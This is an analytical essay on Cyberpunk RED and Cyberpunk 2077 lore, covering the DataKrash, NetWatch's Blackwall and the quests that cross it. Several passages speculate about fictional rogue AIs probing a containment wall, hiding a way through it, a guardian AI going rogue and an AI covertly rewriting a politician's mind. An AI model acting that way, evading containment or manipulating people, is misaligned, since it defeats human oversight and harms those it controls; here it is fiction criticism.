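The R.A.B.I.D.S. are a second program in RED. Bartmoss based them on a twisted version of Soulkiller and designed them to look like himself. They copied themselves until there were hundreds of thousands. At first they attacked only his known enemies, including Arasaka and the computer company EBM, but with Bartmoss no longer alive to restrain them, they came to hate everyone they met. Although he made them on purpose, RED classes them with the AIs that arise by accident, which makes sense if the accident was what they became.

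In RED, the virus ruins the data and the R.A.B.I.D.S. kill people. Accounts based on Cyberpunk 2077 tend to conflate the two. Screen Rant says the R.A.B.I.D.S. corrupted the data, and Sportskeeda also calls them viruses and blames them for the whole DataKrash.

The video game adds military AIs, which its database entry describes as weapons for breaking through an enemy's security in the Net. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, most of the rogue AIs of 2077 began as military AIs that the R.A.B.I.D.S. freed and that then mutated into something extremely dangerous. The entry doesn't explain the mutation. Perhaps the virus rewrote the AIs along with everything else, since an AI is also data.

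In RED's milder version, the virus let AIs and uploaded humans travel freely through the damaged Net, and RED raises the possibility that Bartmoss intended this as a favour to Alt. The database entry ends its account of the crash by saying that this is how rogue AIs were born. That can't be literally true if the 1993 book is still canon, because its rogue AIs were already hiding in other people's machines before the crash. A rogue AI in the older books is one that no longer works for anybody, while in Cyberpunk 2077 it is more like a damaged weapon.

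For a time NetWatch repaired the damage as it occurred. Then its head, a netrunner called Magnificent Curtis, found the virus. Removing it would have meant stripping the operating system out of almost every computer and cyberdeck on Earth. The war had also wrecked many of the land lines and sea cables that carried the Net, and the R.A.B.I.D.S. were killing people who went into it. On 5 March 2023, Curtis and the I-G Overwatch Council released their own code, which spread across the Net and crashed the protocols that let cyberdecks connect. Like Bartmoss's virus, it worked because every machine relied on the same software.

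So NetWatch, not Bartmoss, finally shut down the Net, because it judged that this was safer than leaving it running. NetWatch later built the Blackwall against the AIs that remained.

### Dating the crash

Much of the confusion about the date comes from treating Bartmoss's death, the outbreak and the shutdown as one event. RED dates the death and the outbreak to 2022. It dates the shutdown to 5 March 2023 in its history of the war and to early 2023 in its section on AIs, but its timeline lists the Net as "officially down" in 2025. The later date could refer to a formal announcement of what everyone already knew.

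According to another entry in that timeline, NetWatch tries to clear out the R.A.B.I.D.S. and reopen the Old Net some time between 2035 and 2045, but loses a three-year battle and shuts down the major nodes. This looks like a second failed attempt, but it resembles the first so closely that the designers may have left two versions of one event in the book. The most defensible dates are 2022 for the start of the DataKrash and March 2023 for the end of the worldwide Net.

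According to Screen Rant, Bartmoss's heart stopped in 2020 for unknown reasons. As in CyberGeneration, a freezer kept his mind active in the Net until agents found his apartment about two years later. This can fit with RED if his mind died in the 2022 raid. But in RED a dead man's switch triggers the DataKrash two weeks after his death, while in Screen Rant's account he starts it himself just before the raid. His letter tells readers to watch out "today", which fits Screen Rant's account better, since he wouldn't know the day if he were relying on the switch.

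His body is also hard to reconcile with the tabletop history. In Cyberpunk 2077, V can find it in a landfill outside Night City, still in the freezer. According to a notice, the fifty-year storage contract ran out on 2 April 2075, so it must have begun in 2025, about three years after the strike that obliterated his building in RED. Either somebody dug out the freezer and paid for the storage, or the studio did not check its dates against the tabletop history. V can take his cyberdeck to a netrunner called Nix, who connects to it and is nearly killed by something inside.

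### Hacking after the crash

The local networks of 2045, called CitiNets, are usually air-gapped, meaning that no permanent connection joins one city's network to the next. NetWatch oversees them with money and support from companies. Goggles lay images of the network over a netrunner's view of the real world, so the netrunner can fight a digital monster while still seeing the room.

The rules require a netrunner to be within six metres of an access point, and a wall in between usually blocks the connection. A netrunner who walks out of range without disconnecting first suffers the effects of every piece of Black ICE they have met and not yet beaten.

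Pondsmith and colleagues illustrate this with a sample system. After a break-in at its warehouse, a company called TLB Ltd spends 13,500 eurobucks on a network with four floors. Two pieces of Black ICE guard the first floor, and a password with a difficulty of 8 blocks the second. The third floor has another piece of Black ICE, and the fourth has the control for an automatic gun turret.

Suppose that a netrunner with a rank of 4 in Interface gets past the first floor and tries the password. The player rolls a ten-sided die (1d10) and adds 4:

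1d10 + 4 must be greater than 8

A roll of 4 gives exactly 8 and fails, because the defender wins ties between characters and a total must exceed a fixed difficulty. The player therefore needs a 5 or higher, a 60 per cent chance. If a tie were enough, the chance would be 70 per cent. After a 1 or a 10, the player rolls again and subtracts or adds the second result, but this does not change the odds here because a 1 already fails and a 10 already succeeds.

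The Worm program, which costs 50 eurobucks, adds 2 to attempts on passwords and raises the chance of success to 80 per cent. Repeated attempts also help, if the gamemaster allows them. The general rules forbid a second try unless something has improved the odds, but in the book's example of planting a virus, the netrunner fails and tries again. A netrunner with rank 4 gets three actions a turn inside a network. With three tries and no Worm, the chance of cracking the password is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent.

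A netrunner can permanently change a network only by reaching the bottom floor and leaving a virus there, and a virus can have at most two effects. One of the sample viruses permanently destroys half of a network's floors. It takes ten actions and has a difficulty of 12, so a netrunner with rank 4 must roll a 9 or a 10 and succeeds one time in five. This is about as close as a player can get to repeating the DataKrash, and it damages only one network.

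### What the story blames

Most people in the setting blame Bartmoss for destroying the first Net. Jimenez says everyone knows who did it, and RED's narrator calls Bartmoss insane and psychopathic. The game's World Compendium, as quoted by Sportskeeda, also says his death halted international trade, but in RED's history, Arasaka and Militech were already sinking container ships and releasing plagues in ports, which would have stopped most trade even without Bartmoss.

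He is clearly to blame for the virus. His responsibility for what followed is less clear, because his programs went on to attack people he had not chosen, after he had died. Still, he was careless to release self-copying killer programs without arranging a way to stop them after his death.

Cyberpunk 2077 partly blames the people who built AIs as weapons. Bartmoss's programs could free military AIs only because somebody had built them and used them in the Net. The authorities appear to have reached a similar conclusion. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, they restricted "true" AI after the war because of the destruction AIs had caused during it, but left simpler kinds alone, such as the assistant in everybody's pocket device. This explanation of the DataKrash is incomplete, because military AIs account for some of the Old Net's later dangers but had no part in erasing the world's records.

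The best explanation of how one man's sabotage could reach everybody is the one in RED, that every computer on the Net ran the same code. That code had passed through the machine of one programmer, who had failed to notice a strange file on it. Without the shared code, Bartmoss would have had to infect the world's computers one at a time, with NetWatch trying to stop him, and he might have ruined only a few companies.

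The Net was already full of internal barriers. Companies kept their data in fortresses guarded by Black ICE, and Bartmoss complains in his letter about spikes and traps at every corner. These defences protected machines from intruders but were useless against a virus that had come with the operating system.

The people who rebuilt the Net solved only part of the problem. Air gaps would stop a virus from spreading between cities, but the networks of 2045 run on META, a language programmers introduced around 2035 to unify the surviving operating systems. Anyone who tampered with META, as Bartmoss did with Ihara's code, could in principle put a virus into every city before it did any harm. A timer could then set it off despite the air gaps.

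## How the Blackwall works and what it costs

Air gaps kept the new city networks apart, but they did not remove the AIs from the Old Net, whose computers were still running. NetWatch's shutdown of March 2023 had only stopped people from connecting to them. Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz, quest director of Cyberpunk 2077, told TheGamer that nobody could shut the old network down because it had too many servers around the world. The idea was to contain it and give people a safe but slower and smaller separate network.

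The Blackwall is the boundary between the two. It is software and doesn't follow geography, so a single old computer system can end up on both sides of it. The fan wiki's article on the wall, which the Chinese guide Vgover's *最后防线* ("The Last Line of Defence") reproduces in English, mentions that the wall often cuts old systems in half and that people then tell stories of haunted data. The article doesn't explain the hauntings, but if something on the far side kept changing its half of a system, the near half would probably behave oddly.

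### What the wall stops

The wall is supposed to keep rogue AIs out of the usable Net. According to the same article, it blocks those it can identify, which leaves open what happens to the others. Neither the article nor the game's database entry explains how the wall identifies rogue AIs.

The Blackwall could admit only what is on an approved list, so that a rogue AI would have to pass for a permitted one. It could also work from a blocklist, which would let anything unfamiliar through. The wiki's wording fits a blocklist slightly better, but it is only a fan's summary. NetWatch hunts unlicensed AIs, so someone must issue licences, which the Blackwall could in principle check.

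Rogue AIs were good at disguise long before the Blackwall existed. The Blackwall might not be able to distinguish an AI that had compressed itself into a spore from other old data. It is also unclear what the Blackwall could detect in an AI that was rogue only in the older sense of having left its owner, since leaving need not change an AI's code.

The Blackwall may even make rogue AIs harder to keep out. NetWatch needs to know what they look like now to recognise them, but the wall keeps people from going to see. Tomaszkiewicz said that nobody really knows how advanced these AIs are, because they have run for many years without any checks. NetWatch presumably learns something from the ones that try to get in. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, the AIs constantly probe the wall for weaknesses.

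A netrunner heading for the Blackwall is in danger before reaching it. Lead quest designer Paweł Sasko told Game Informer that V gets into a bathtub full of ice for a deep dive because a netrunner's body overheats like a computer. Someone else has to keep adding ice, or the heat could fry V's brain. The Blackwall itself uses Black ICE to close off the contaminated parts of the Net.

Anyone who gets past the Blackwall has to survive the Old Net. According to TV Tropes, even if no AI interferes, the Old Net can cause madness or cyberpsychosis, the setting's name for a violent breakdown in someone with implants. In the wiki's paraphrase, Alt Cunningham says the best way to survive there is to take a human form, to avoid turning into pure data.

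Tomaszkiewicz compared trying to get past the Blackwall to suicide and said that no netrunner who tried it had ever come back. Game Informer writes that few have. The game supports the weaker claim, since V meets Alt on the far side and returns.

Reaching the Blackwall seems to be much easier than crossing it. In the mission "Disasterpiece", V buys an illegal recording of a man's experience of being cut up by Scavengers, gang members who kill people for their implants. V can learn from the recording's layers that the victim was a netrunner and that the gang plugged him directly into the Blackwall. The recording stops before the worst of it. Scavengers aren't known for their skill in the Net, so ordinary criminals can evidently find the wall even if they have no hope of getting through.

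### NetWatch's part and Mosley's trash bag

NetWatch existed before the DataKrash, although TheGamer says the United Nations created it to undo Bartmoss's damage. Another of the guide's pages, Vgover's *賽博朋克網警* ("Cyberpunk's Net Police"), says NetWatch began in 1991 as a private British security company and became a worldwide police agency in 2013 under a treaty between the United States and Europe. In the older Cyberpunk 2020 version, the treaty was between the United Nations and the World Communications Network.

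The same page reproduces the Chinese text of the game's database entry on NetWatch. According to the entry, NetWatch maintains the wall, guards data fortresses, removes malicious software and arrests troublesome netrunners. The wiki text beside it adds that the organization mainly aims to arrest and imprison people but also uses Black ICE to kill or maim them.

In the mission "I Walk the Line", an agent called Bryce Mosley tells V how this work is going. Dot Esports explains that the Voodoo Boys, a gang of netrunners, send V to an abandoned shopping mall to find Mosley, who tells V that the gang regards V as disposable. In the dialogue on TV Tropes, he asks V how many attacks from beyond the wall NetWatch neutralised in the past year, but never gives the number. He says the wall is more like "a torn-open trash bag taped over a busted window" than the great border wall people imagine will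 protect humanity forever. In Vgover's Chinese version, he compares it to a tattered plastic bag over a draughty window.

Mosley has a reason to exaggerate. He wants V to side with NetWatch against the people who sent V, and a weaker wall makes NetWatch more necessary. But his account also contradicts his agency's heroic public image. The game's database entry on the wall partly supports him. It mentions attacks that agents failed to hush up and suggests that the wall is less solid than people think. If he is right, the usable Net is safe only as long as NetWatch's staff keep dealing with whatever gets through.

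Alt gives another reason the AIs have not done more damage. PC Gamer's *There's a bunch of secret dialogue in Cyberpunk 2077's main quest* describes a speech that players hear only if they finish the Phantom Liberty expansion before the main story. In it, Alt tells V that the entities beyond the wall want a tangible form, and that human technology is still too rudimentary to give them one. She says this limitation "keeps them at bay" but won't last.

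Alt has lived among these AIs, so she is better placed to know than anyone else V can ask, but V can't check what she says. Her explanation and Mosley's could both be true. The wall may keep most AIs out of the usable Net, while crude technology limits what those that slip through can do in the physical world. If so, some of the protection credited to the wall comes from the shortage of good robots.

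### Two accounts of its construction

Cyberpunk RED and Cyberpunk 2077 differ on how the Blackwall came about. In RED, NetWatch has gone twenty-two years without a Net to police. After it failed to retake the Old Net, which its staff called the Dungeon, its main job was rescuing inexperienced netrunners who had entered through backdoors. Agents pulled them out and fled before the worst Black ICE arrived.

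By 2045, NetWatch's prospects have improved. Its head, Magnificent Curtis, and his team have written software that can tackle the Black ICE and the R.A.B.I.D.S., with help from Alt and a group of Transcendental Sentience AIs, the huge minds that supposedly arise from the Net itself. According to Pondsmith and colleagues, these AIs seem to be the only inhabitants of the Net that can control every other kind of AI, so they are worth bargaining with, even though NetWatch fears them most. NetWatch, these AIs and Alt's fellow uploaded humans are also working together on a secret project called the Black Wall, which appears in no official document.

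RED's passage on the project gives no start date, and the date of 2044 comes from the wiki's article. Neither gives a completion date, but the work is still going on in 2045, RED's present, so it presumably ended later.

The database entry in Cyberpunk 2077, which Vgover reproduces in Chinese, doesn't mention any partners. In this account, attempts to rebuild the Net had failed, and AIs were threatening companies, usually the ones that had created them. NetWatch gave up on rebuilding and had dozens of its best netrunners build the wall. It appeared without warning, and netrunners caught on the far side could neither disconnect safely nor survive there indefinitely.

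The surprise fits RED's account, because a project that nobody had written down was unlikely to be announced. The missing AI partners aren't a serious problem either, because NetWatch would not want the public to know that it had negotiated with the AIs it was warning everybody about. By 2077, according to the Cyberpunk Wiki, the story that AIs helped to build the wall is only a persistent rumour. TheGamer reports a stronger version, in which NetWatch succeeded only because the AIs let it.

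In its description of the setting, RED's rulebook states directly that the AIs cooperated, so the evidence is stronger than the word "rumour" suggests. The rulebook doesn't say why they agreed or whether they could have stopped the project.

The two games are harder to reconcile on the project's purpose. In RED, NetWatch wants a deal that would let people use the Old Net again in a form acceptable to both sides. In Cyberpunk 2077, it has given up on the Old Net. Perhaps the talks failed after 2045 and NetWatch built the wall anyway.

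The wall may also have been the deal itself. This is a guess, but it would explain why minds that live in the Old Net helped build a wall around it. Most of the uploaded humans in RED want to be left alone, and a wall that kills visiting netrunners would help with that. TheGamer says the wall was meant to keep people in as much as to keep AIs out. If it began as an agreed border, the AIs probing it would be the ones that never accepted the agreement.

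### The wall as an AI

The game's database entry on artificial intelligence calls the Blackwall "a powerful artificial intelligence with only one job", to keep rogue AIs out of what survived of the Net. The wiki's article on the wall describes it as an AI disguised as ICE. The entry on NetWatch describes it only as an ICE barrier. All three descriptions could be true if an AI runs the ICE, and NetWatch would have good reason to tell the public only about the ICE.

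If the Blackwall is an AI, others patrolled the Net before it. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, AIs called Angels watched over data transfers and long-distance links in the 2020s and investigated anything strange before a human had to get involved. An AI guard makes practical sense because the AIs beyond the wall constantly test it, and human guards would probably be too slow.

If the wall is an AI, it could go rogue too. The wiki's article calls the wall a stopgap for this reason. It also reports that the Voodoo Boys think the wall is bound to go rogue and want to be in the rogue AIs' favour when they return. Contributors to TV Tropes think the wall may turn on humanity. The game's database entry identifies the wall as an AI but doesn't warn that it could go rogue.

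If the Blackwall went rogue, the result would depend on the meaning of "rogue." In the older books' sense, the wall would stop serving NetWatch, but it might keep blocking AIs for its own reasons and only refuse maintenance. In the Cyberpunk 2077 sense, it would become something like the military AIs that mutated after the DataKrash, and it might attack people or let everything through. The Voodoo Boys expect the AIs to come back, so they must have something like the second sense in mind.

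The Blackwall has only one job, which is a reason to worry less about it. The simplest AIs in the setting also do just one job, and a wall of that type would have little reason to want anything else. However, the military AIs had one job too, and they still mutated. A simple AI would also probably be bad at spotting a clever one pretending to be ordinary software. NetWatch needs a guard that understands rogue AIs well enough to catch them, and a guard that understands them better is likely to have more in common with them.

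If AIs did help to build the wall, NetWatch also had to trust their work. The AIs could have hidden a way through it, much as Bartmoss hid his virus in the Net's new code, and NetWatch, which found that virus too late, might not find the gap in time either. Neither RED nor the database entry hints that they did this, but an easy way out would make their willingness to help less puzzling.

### Data, lives and power

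The most obvious loss is the data on the far side. The wiki's article describes humanity as giving up invaluable resources and knowledge to keep the Net safe, and Tomaszkiewicz said that there is a lot of data there, along with old programs. But Bartmoss's virus had already erased or scrambled much of the Old Net by the time NetWatch sealed it. The loss caused by the wall itself is whatever was still readable, and nobody can estimate that without going there to look. NetWatch also permanently closed the old access points, which made it much harder to recover the data later with better tools.

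According to the database entry on the wall, people also lost the great technical advances that self-aware AIs could have brought. The loss is only partial, since by 2077, in the Cyberpunk Wiki's account, governments and companies use AIs every day. Geroi works on the Soviet Union's most urgent problems, Virginia Granchester has written some of the most admired literature of the period, and Delamain runs a very profitable taxi company in Night City. PC Gamer thinks the game implies that Delamain escaped from beyond the wall, which would mean the wall should have stopped one of the setting's most useful AIs.

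None of the accounts gives the number of netrunners who died when the wall went up. In RED, the people who go into the Old Net in these years are mostly trespassers, and NetWatch's agents had made it their job to rescue them. Putting up the wall meant abandoning these people. According to the database entry, NetWatch dealt with the AIs and some troublesome hackers at the same time. The entry doesn't quite state that killing the hackers was part of the plan, but contributors to TV Tropes infer that it was.

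NetWatch may have had good reasons for giving no warning. A public warning would have reached the AIs too, and they could have crossed before the wall was ready. Leaving an exit open for stranded netrunners would also have been dangerous, because any AI that could imitate a human could have used it. Uploaded humans would have been especially hard to turn away, since they remember being human and may believe they still are. But NetWatch also had a grudge against many of the people it left behind, and the game gives no sign that it tried to save them.

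According to the database entry, NetWatch made up for the lost technology by creating new tools that gave it more power over the Net than it had ever had. The entry on NetWatch is sarcastic about how it uses this power. It invites readers to look at the security agreement every user receives, and warns that as soon as they break a rule, a keen recruit at the nearest office will open a file on them.

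Pondsmith and colleagues describe NetWatch as officially non-governmental but mostly funded by governments, megacorporations and similar organisations. Ordinary users have no say in its rules but must accept them. They also can't judge whether the danger justifies the rules because, by Mosley's account, nobody in the city outside NetWatch knows how many attacks there are. This secrecy would help an agency that wanted to exaggerate the threat, although the database confirms that some attacks are real.

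### NetWatch's defence

NetWatch can answer that nothing else had worked. It had failed to repair the Net or take it back by force, it couldn't remove Bartmoss's virus, and nobody could switch off all the servers. Game Informer describes NetWatch as wanting order and no repeat of history, a reasonable aim after the DataKrash. The database entry on AI is also sympathetic, describing NetWatch's netrunners as "forced" to design the wall.

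RED complicates this defence. By 2045, Curtis's team had software that could tackle the R.A.B.I.D.S. and the Black ICE, and it was negotiating to reopen the Old Net. Nothing in the rulebook shows that the software could handle the other rogue AIs, so NetWatch may still have been right that it needed a wall. But to show that the wall was the only option left, NetWatch would have to explain what became of the negotiations. Even if everything else had failed, that wouldn't justify the new powers. The database entry describes them as compensation for what NetWatch gave up by building the wall, and nothing suggests that the wall would fall without them.

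## Who crosses the Blackwall in Cyberpunk 2077, and why

Although officially nobody goes past the Blackwall, two of Night City's gangs try to reach the AIs behind it during Cyberpunk 2077, and V crosses it with the help of one of them. In the animated series based on the game, Arasaka has also sent children into the Old Net. Something may also have come through the other way. Somebody is rewriting the mind of a mayoral candidate, and Johnny Silverhand suspects a rogue AI.

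### What the Voodoo Boys want

The Voodoo Boys are a mostly Haitian gang that more or less governs the district of Pacifica. After climate change destroyed Haiti in 2062, companies hired refugees cheaply to build hotels and amusement rides in Pacifica. A war scared off the investors in 2069 and left the builders without work, according to what looks like a document from the game, copied by the site vgbaike. They stayed in the half-finished resort, and the gang became their protectors. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, locals named the gang after an unrelated one from the 2020s that it reminded them of, and outsiders don't know what the members call themselves.

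The gang seems to have several reasons for wanting to cross. It expects the wall to fail and wants to be in the AIs' favour when that happens, and PC Gamer also describes it as preparing for a catastrophe. According to Game Informer's preview, the gang believes that contact with the free AIs would extend its power over the Net and give it the upper hand against NetWatch. An unsourced passage on the Cyberpunk Wiki adds a religious motive. It says the gang's priests are elite netrunners who have replaced heaven with the Net's promise of eternal life and all-knowing AIs.

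These motives are broadly compatible. Someone who expects the AIs to return has a reason to befriend them, whether they are gods or just the stronger side. But only their expected return makes the crossing urgent, since people seeking power or eternal life could wait for a safer method.

The plan also assumes that the AIs would remember a favour, and there is little reason to think they would. Alt Cunningham says the entities beyond the wall want a physical form, which the gang can't easily give them. Some of the gang's own members thought the plan too dangerous. One of them, Wilky LaGuerre, broke with the gang's leader, Brigitte, over it and took his followers to another district, Dogtown.

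### The choice in "I Walk the Line"

V goes to the Voodoo Boys because they offer the best chance of reaching Alt. Placide, Brigitte's second-in-command, promises V a meeting with her in return for finding a netrunner in the abandoned mall. The netrunner is Mosley, the NetWatch agent who compares the Blackwall to a torn trash bag. According to Dot Esports, he tells V that the gang calls a disposable agent a "ranyon" and that it intends V to burn along with him.

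The weapon is a virus that the gang has put into V's system. According to Pro Game Guides, Mosley offers V a trade. If V lets him walk away, he will remove the virus and release Brigitte and another gang member, Ti Neptune, whom NetWatch is holding. He also gives V a data shard containing a kill code. Placide, already suspicious, calls as V leaves.

V can refuse Mosley's offer and carry out Placide's plan. In Destructoid's account, V overpowers Mosley and connects to him, and Placide sets off the virus, which kills Mosley and every other NetWatch agent on his local network. V survives only because of the Relic.

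Mosley was right about the virus, since it would have killed almost anyone else who carried it. That makes him a little more believable about the condition of the Blackwall, though he still has a reason to exaggerate it.

Brigitte goes free either way and takes V to the next stage.

### Through the wall in "Transmission"

She leads V to the chapel of the Pacifica Serenity Bible Church and down into the tunnels, where the gang keeps its servers in old train cars. According to Gamecytus, she says there that she wants Alt's help to get past the Blackwall. Alt once loved Silverhand, so data from his engram should help the gang find her.

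SegmentNext's *Cyberpunk 2077 Transmission Quest Walkthrough* describes the plan slightly differently, as a way to call Alt forth, which would make Silverhand's engram bait. The difference may not matter much, because Alt has had more than fifty years to learn how to hide in the Net, and Brigitte would probably not find her unless Alt wanted to know who was looking for her.

Game8 lists the steps of the crossing. V lies down in an ice bath and connects to the gang's data fortress. Brigitte then puts V into a simulation of the past to search for Alt. There, V picks up a microphone and relives Silverhand's memories of Alt's kidnapping, in the mission "Never Fade Away". V then returns to the fortress, speaks to Brigitte again and goes through the Blackwall.

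The crossing is surprisingly easy after all the warnings. The gang's equipment and its long experience of probing the wall must have helped. It probably also mattered that Alt was on the other side and willing to talk. She brings V and Silverhand to another part of the Net, where she offers V a bargain.

If V accepted Mosley's trade, NetWatch forces its way in during the crossing, presumably with the kill code. V wakes in the ice bath surrounded by dead Voodoo Boys, including Brigitte, according to Game8. V then has to sneak or fight past the survivors, and GamesRadar+'s *The best Cyberpunk 2077 NetWatch Agent choice explained* describes a final fight with Placide in the chapel. If V refused the trade, the gang is still alive, and Brigitte admits that it has been using V from the start. V can walk away or attack them.

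In later dialogue, according to the Cyberpunk Wiki, the Voodoo Boys of Pacifica have either been wiped out or gone beyond the Blackwall with Alt's help and disappeared from public view. The second outcome is what Brigitte wanted.

In a line that Games Atlas quotes, Mosley tells V that if the gang breaches the wall, "we're all fucked", but the game shows no disaster after the Voodoo Boys cross. Someone who already lived beyond the wall helped them, which may be quite different from tearing a hole in it, and any damage could take longer to appear than V has left to live. Stopping them does serious known harm, because Mosley's trade leads to the deaths of the people who had kept order in Pacifica, a district with no police.

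### Maelstrom and Lilith

Members of Maelstrom, another Night City gang, replace as much of their bodies as they can with machinery. According to TV Tropes' *Cyberpunk 2077 / Tropes M to R*, they treat cyberpsychosis as a path to enlightenment. The risk of a breakdown in the Old Net would therefore be a reason for them to go there.

In the mission "Bloody Ritual", a fixer named Regina sends V to investigate a cyberpsycho in the Northside district. V finds what is left of the Maelstrom gang's attempt to summon an AI called Lilith. A huge sigil covers the ground in blood. A cultist babbles at V and passes out, and V can take a locked shard from him. Gamer Journalist's *How to Crack the Ritual Shard in Cyberpunk 2077* describes the object in the middle of the sigil as a fridge full of human gore, while PowerPyx identifies it as an ice bath. After V examines the bodies and returns to the object,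 a cyberpsycho named Zaria Hughes climbs out and attacks.

If it is an ice bath, the ritual was probably a serious attempt to reach the Old Net, because Brigitte uses an ice bath for V's dive too. The blood on the floor has no effect on a computer network, so Maelstrom seems to have added a religious ceremony to a procedure that works without one.

It is harder to tell whether Lilith answered. The Cyberpunk Wiki lists Lilith among the AIs of 2077, so its editors evidently don't think the gang made the name up. But Hughes's condition doesn't prove that an AI reached her, because a badly prepared dive into the Old Net could have done the same to her without any AI involved.

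### Spirits and possession

Both gangs treat AIs much as other people treat spirits. *The World is a Maze of Illusions* (Moyzhes and Sebag, 2025) argues that Night City only looks secular. It calls the city's world "enchanted", meaning that nonhuman minds are everywhere, people can't be sure what is making them act, and categories such as living and dead keep breaking down.

Moyzhes and Sebag trace much of this to William Gibson, whose second novel, *Count Zero* (1986), has AIs that present themselves as loa, the spirits of Vodou. They read the Voodoo Boys as an homage to Gibson's use of black religious traditions, and they connect the AIs that take over humans in his books with spirit possession in Caribbean religion. They also liken V's meeting with Alt to Dante's visit to purgatory and point out that the game's characters make the same comparison.

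Moyzhes and Sebag's larger claim is that the way the game's world behaves supports the beliefs of its religious characters, even though nearly all of them are at the edges of society, as immigrants, gang members, convicts or monks. Their main example is "Fool on the Hill", a side quest about tarot cards, but the Voodoo Boys also fit the claim at least partly. They are right that powerful minds exist beyond the wall, but nothing in the game confirms their belief that these minds will reward whoever approaches them first.

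Moyzhes and Sebag mention that critics often find cyberpunk's treatment of real religions insensitive and colonial. The criticism is partly fair here, since Vodou is a living religion and much of what the player sees of it is bones, tattoos and a frightening reputation.

They also argue that rules can take the mystery out of a game. In the tabletop versions, every implant lowers a character's Humanity score, which measures how human a cyborg still is. Cyberpunk RED similarly sorts the AIs into types. A player who knows that the thing behind the wall is probably a damaged military AI has less reason to think of spirits than a Maelstrom cultist does.

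### Who is changing Jefferson Peralez?

The closest thing to possession in the main game happens to Jefferson Peralez, who is running for mayor of Night City after the death of the previous mayor, Lucius Rhyne. In the first of two missions about Peralez, "I Fought the Law", he and his wife Elizabeth hire V to investigate the death, and V discovers that a booby-trapped recording killed Rhyne. In the second, "Dream On", the couple call V back because Jefferson woke in the night and saw an intruder, but in the morning there was no sign of one.

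Jefferson and Elizabeth Peralez misremember small things. Elizabeth tells V about the lovely blue roses at their wedding, but the roses in the photograph are red. Messages on the computers show that Jefferson has been having trouble with his memory. V follows a trail of blood to a hidden room full of monitoring equipment, which is wired to a rooftop dish sending data to a nearby van. V chases the van to a yard guarded by hired Maelstrom members and breaks into the van's system. According to Kotaku Australia's *Cyberpunk 2077 Don't Miss Its Most Chilling and Mysterious Questline* (2022), V learns that somebody is gradually overwriting the personalities of both Peralezes.

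Elizabeth has already guessed part of the truth. According to GamesRadar+'s *Every time I replay Cyberpunk 2077's most unsettling quest*, she tells V that Jefferson stopped reading, forgot his favourite film and changed his taste in music overnight. The player can also notice that he is polite on the phone in the first mission and crude in the second. Elizabeth asks V not to tell him. On the way to meet him, a stranger calls to warn V off, and V blacks out and collapses. V must then tell Jefferson the truth or blame a political rival.

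Silverhand suspects that a rogue AI is taking over Jefferson's brain. He has no proof, but some details in the game support him. The Cyberpunk Wiki records an urban legend about "blue eyed people", rogue AIs that have taken over human bodies and secretly steer politics and finance. During V's talk with Jefferson, a man with glowing blue eyes watches from a distance, and if V scans him, his name comes up as Mr. Blue Eyes.

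The eyes alone are weak evidence. As PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077 sleuths are unravelling the game's biggest mystery* points out, people's eyes glow when they take a call or transfer money. They also glow when someone is acting as a "doll", a person through whom someone else speaks. Mr. Blue Eyes could therefore be the mouthpiece of an ordinary human.

PC Gamer also describes Garry the Prophet, a street preacher who shouts that blue-eyed aliens control the politicians. He has a faulty chip in his head and picks up transmissions that use old technology. Silverhand notices that the device in the Peralez apartment also uses old technology, to avoid interception, so Garry may be hearing something real and misunderstanding it. One of his followers later reports that black-suited agents with glowing blue eyes have taken him away. If the follower is telling the truth, several blue-eyed people are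 working together, but a company could give its agents blue eyes as easily as an AI could.

Players have found other clues that seem less useful. Mr. Blue Eyes, Garry and Jefferson all wear the same ring, but so do an Arasaka agent and a man at a table, and the artists may simply have reused it. The game's files label Mr. Blue Eyes as Morgan Blackhand, a famous mercenary whom Mike Pondsmith played in his own tabletop games. Players never see this label, and it could be left over from an earlier plan.

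The main human suspect is a company called Night Corp. Near the start of the game, V rescues one of its netrunners, Sandra Dorsett, and can later read her stolen files. According to Dot Esports, they describe Operation Carpe Noctem, an experiment with an AI that would eventually let Night Corp condition anyone it chose. In PC Gamer's summary, the company is already brainwashing employees and controlling them with a rogue AI, which is very close to what is happening to Jefferson. PC Gamer also suggests that the motive is Jefferson's refusal to work with the companies that want to influence him.

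But even if Night Corp is responsible, an AI is probably still doing the rewriting. The two theories disagree about whether Night Corp is using the AI to get a mayor it can control or the AI is using Night Corp. The AI may also never have come through the Blackwall, since Night Corp would not need to fetch one if it could build its own.

The expansion adds a small clue about who controls Jefferson. Gamepressure's *Phantom Liberty expanded on the most mysterious quest from Cyberpunk 2077* reports, from a graphic that a Reddit user posted, that a hospital laptop in one of the expansion's endings shows what Jefferson did as mayor. If V told him the truth, he backs NetWatch, which is fighting the people who control him. If V lied, he limits NetWatch's influence and expands the area where the city police operate. So whoever is controlling him seems to want a weaker NetWatch. A rogue AI or a company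 with an illegal AI project would want that, while an ordinary political conspiracy would have less reason to care.

Mr. Blue Eyes is hard to identify. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, in one ending he hires V to steal data from the Crystal Palace, a space station, and promises to help V survive in return. GGRecon's *Everything we know about Mr Blue Eyes in Cyberpunk 2077* says Silverhand guesses at this point that he is an AI that has got past the Blackwall. PC Gamer places Silverhand's theory at the end of "Dream On", which makes more sense because Silverhand has already left V's head in that ending. The Nerd Stash links Mr. Blue Eyes to a proxy who arranges a flight for Song So Mi, a netrunner in Phantom Liberty, but concludes that no one truly knows who he is.

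Lead quest director Paweł Sasko has confirmed that the mystery in "Dream On" is deliberate, and Patrick Mills, who wrote the quest, said he wanted V to make a choice and not be around for the consequences. An AI is probably altering Jefferson's mind, and Night Corp is its most likely source. Elizabeth may be helping. In some endings, Jefferson wins the election and calls V to say he suspects her, though someone in his position might suspect anyone.

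### Arasaka's children in the Old Net

In *Cyberpunk: Edgerunners*, the 2022 animated series that CD Projekt Red made with the Japanese studio Trigger, Arasaka has a much simpler motive for sending people into the Old Net: it wants the data that was lost there. In the seventh episode, "Stronger", a netrunner called Lucy tells her boyfriend, David Martinez, that the company raised and trained her as a child to retrieve this data. Rogue AIs and malicious software killed most of the other children, and she was the only survivor to escape to Night City.

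Lucy's story shows that Arasaka thought the abandoned data was worth the lives of a group of children. The company presumably had some successes, or it would have stopped sending them. The children must have gone through the Blackwall or found a way around it. Lucy's survival is hard to reconcile with Tomaszkiewicz's remark that nobody who tried to cross had ever come back, though perhaps nobody outside Arasaka knew of any survivors. She later killed Arasaka agents to protect David from another of the company's experiments.

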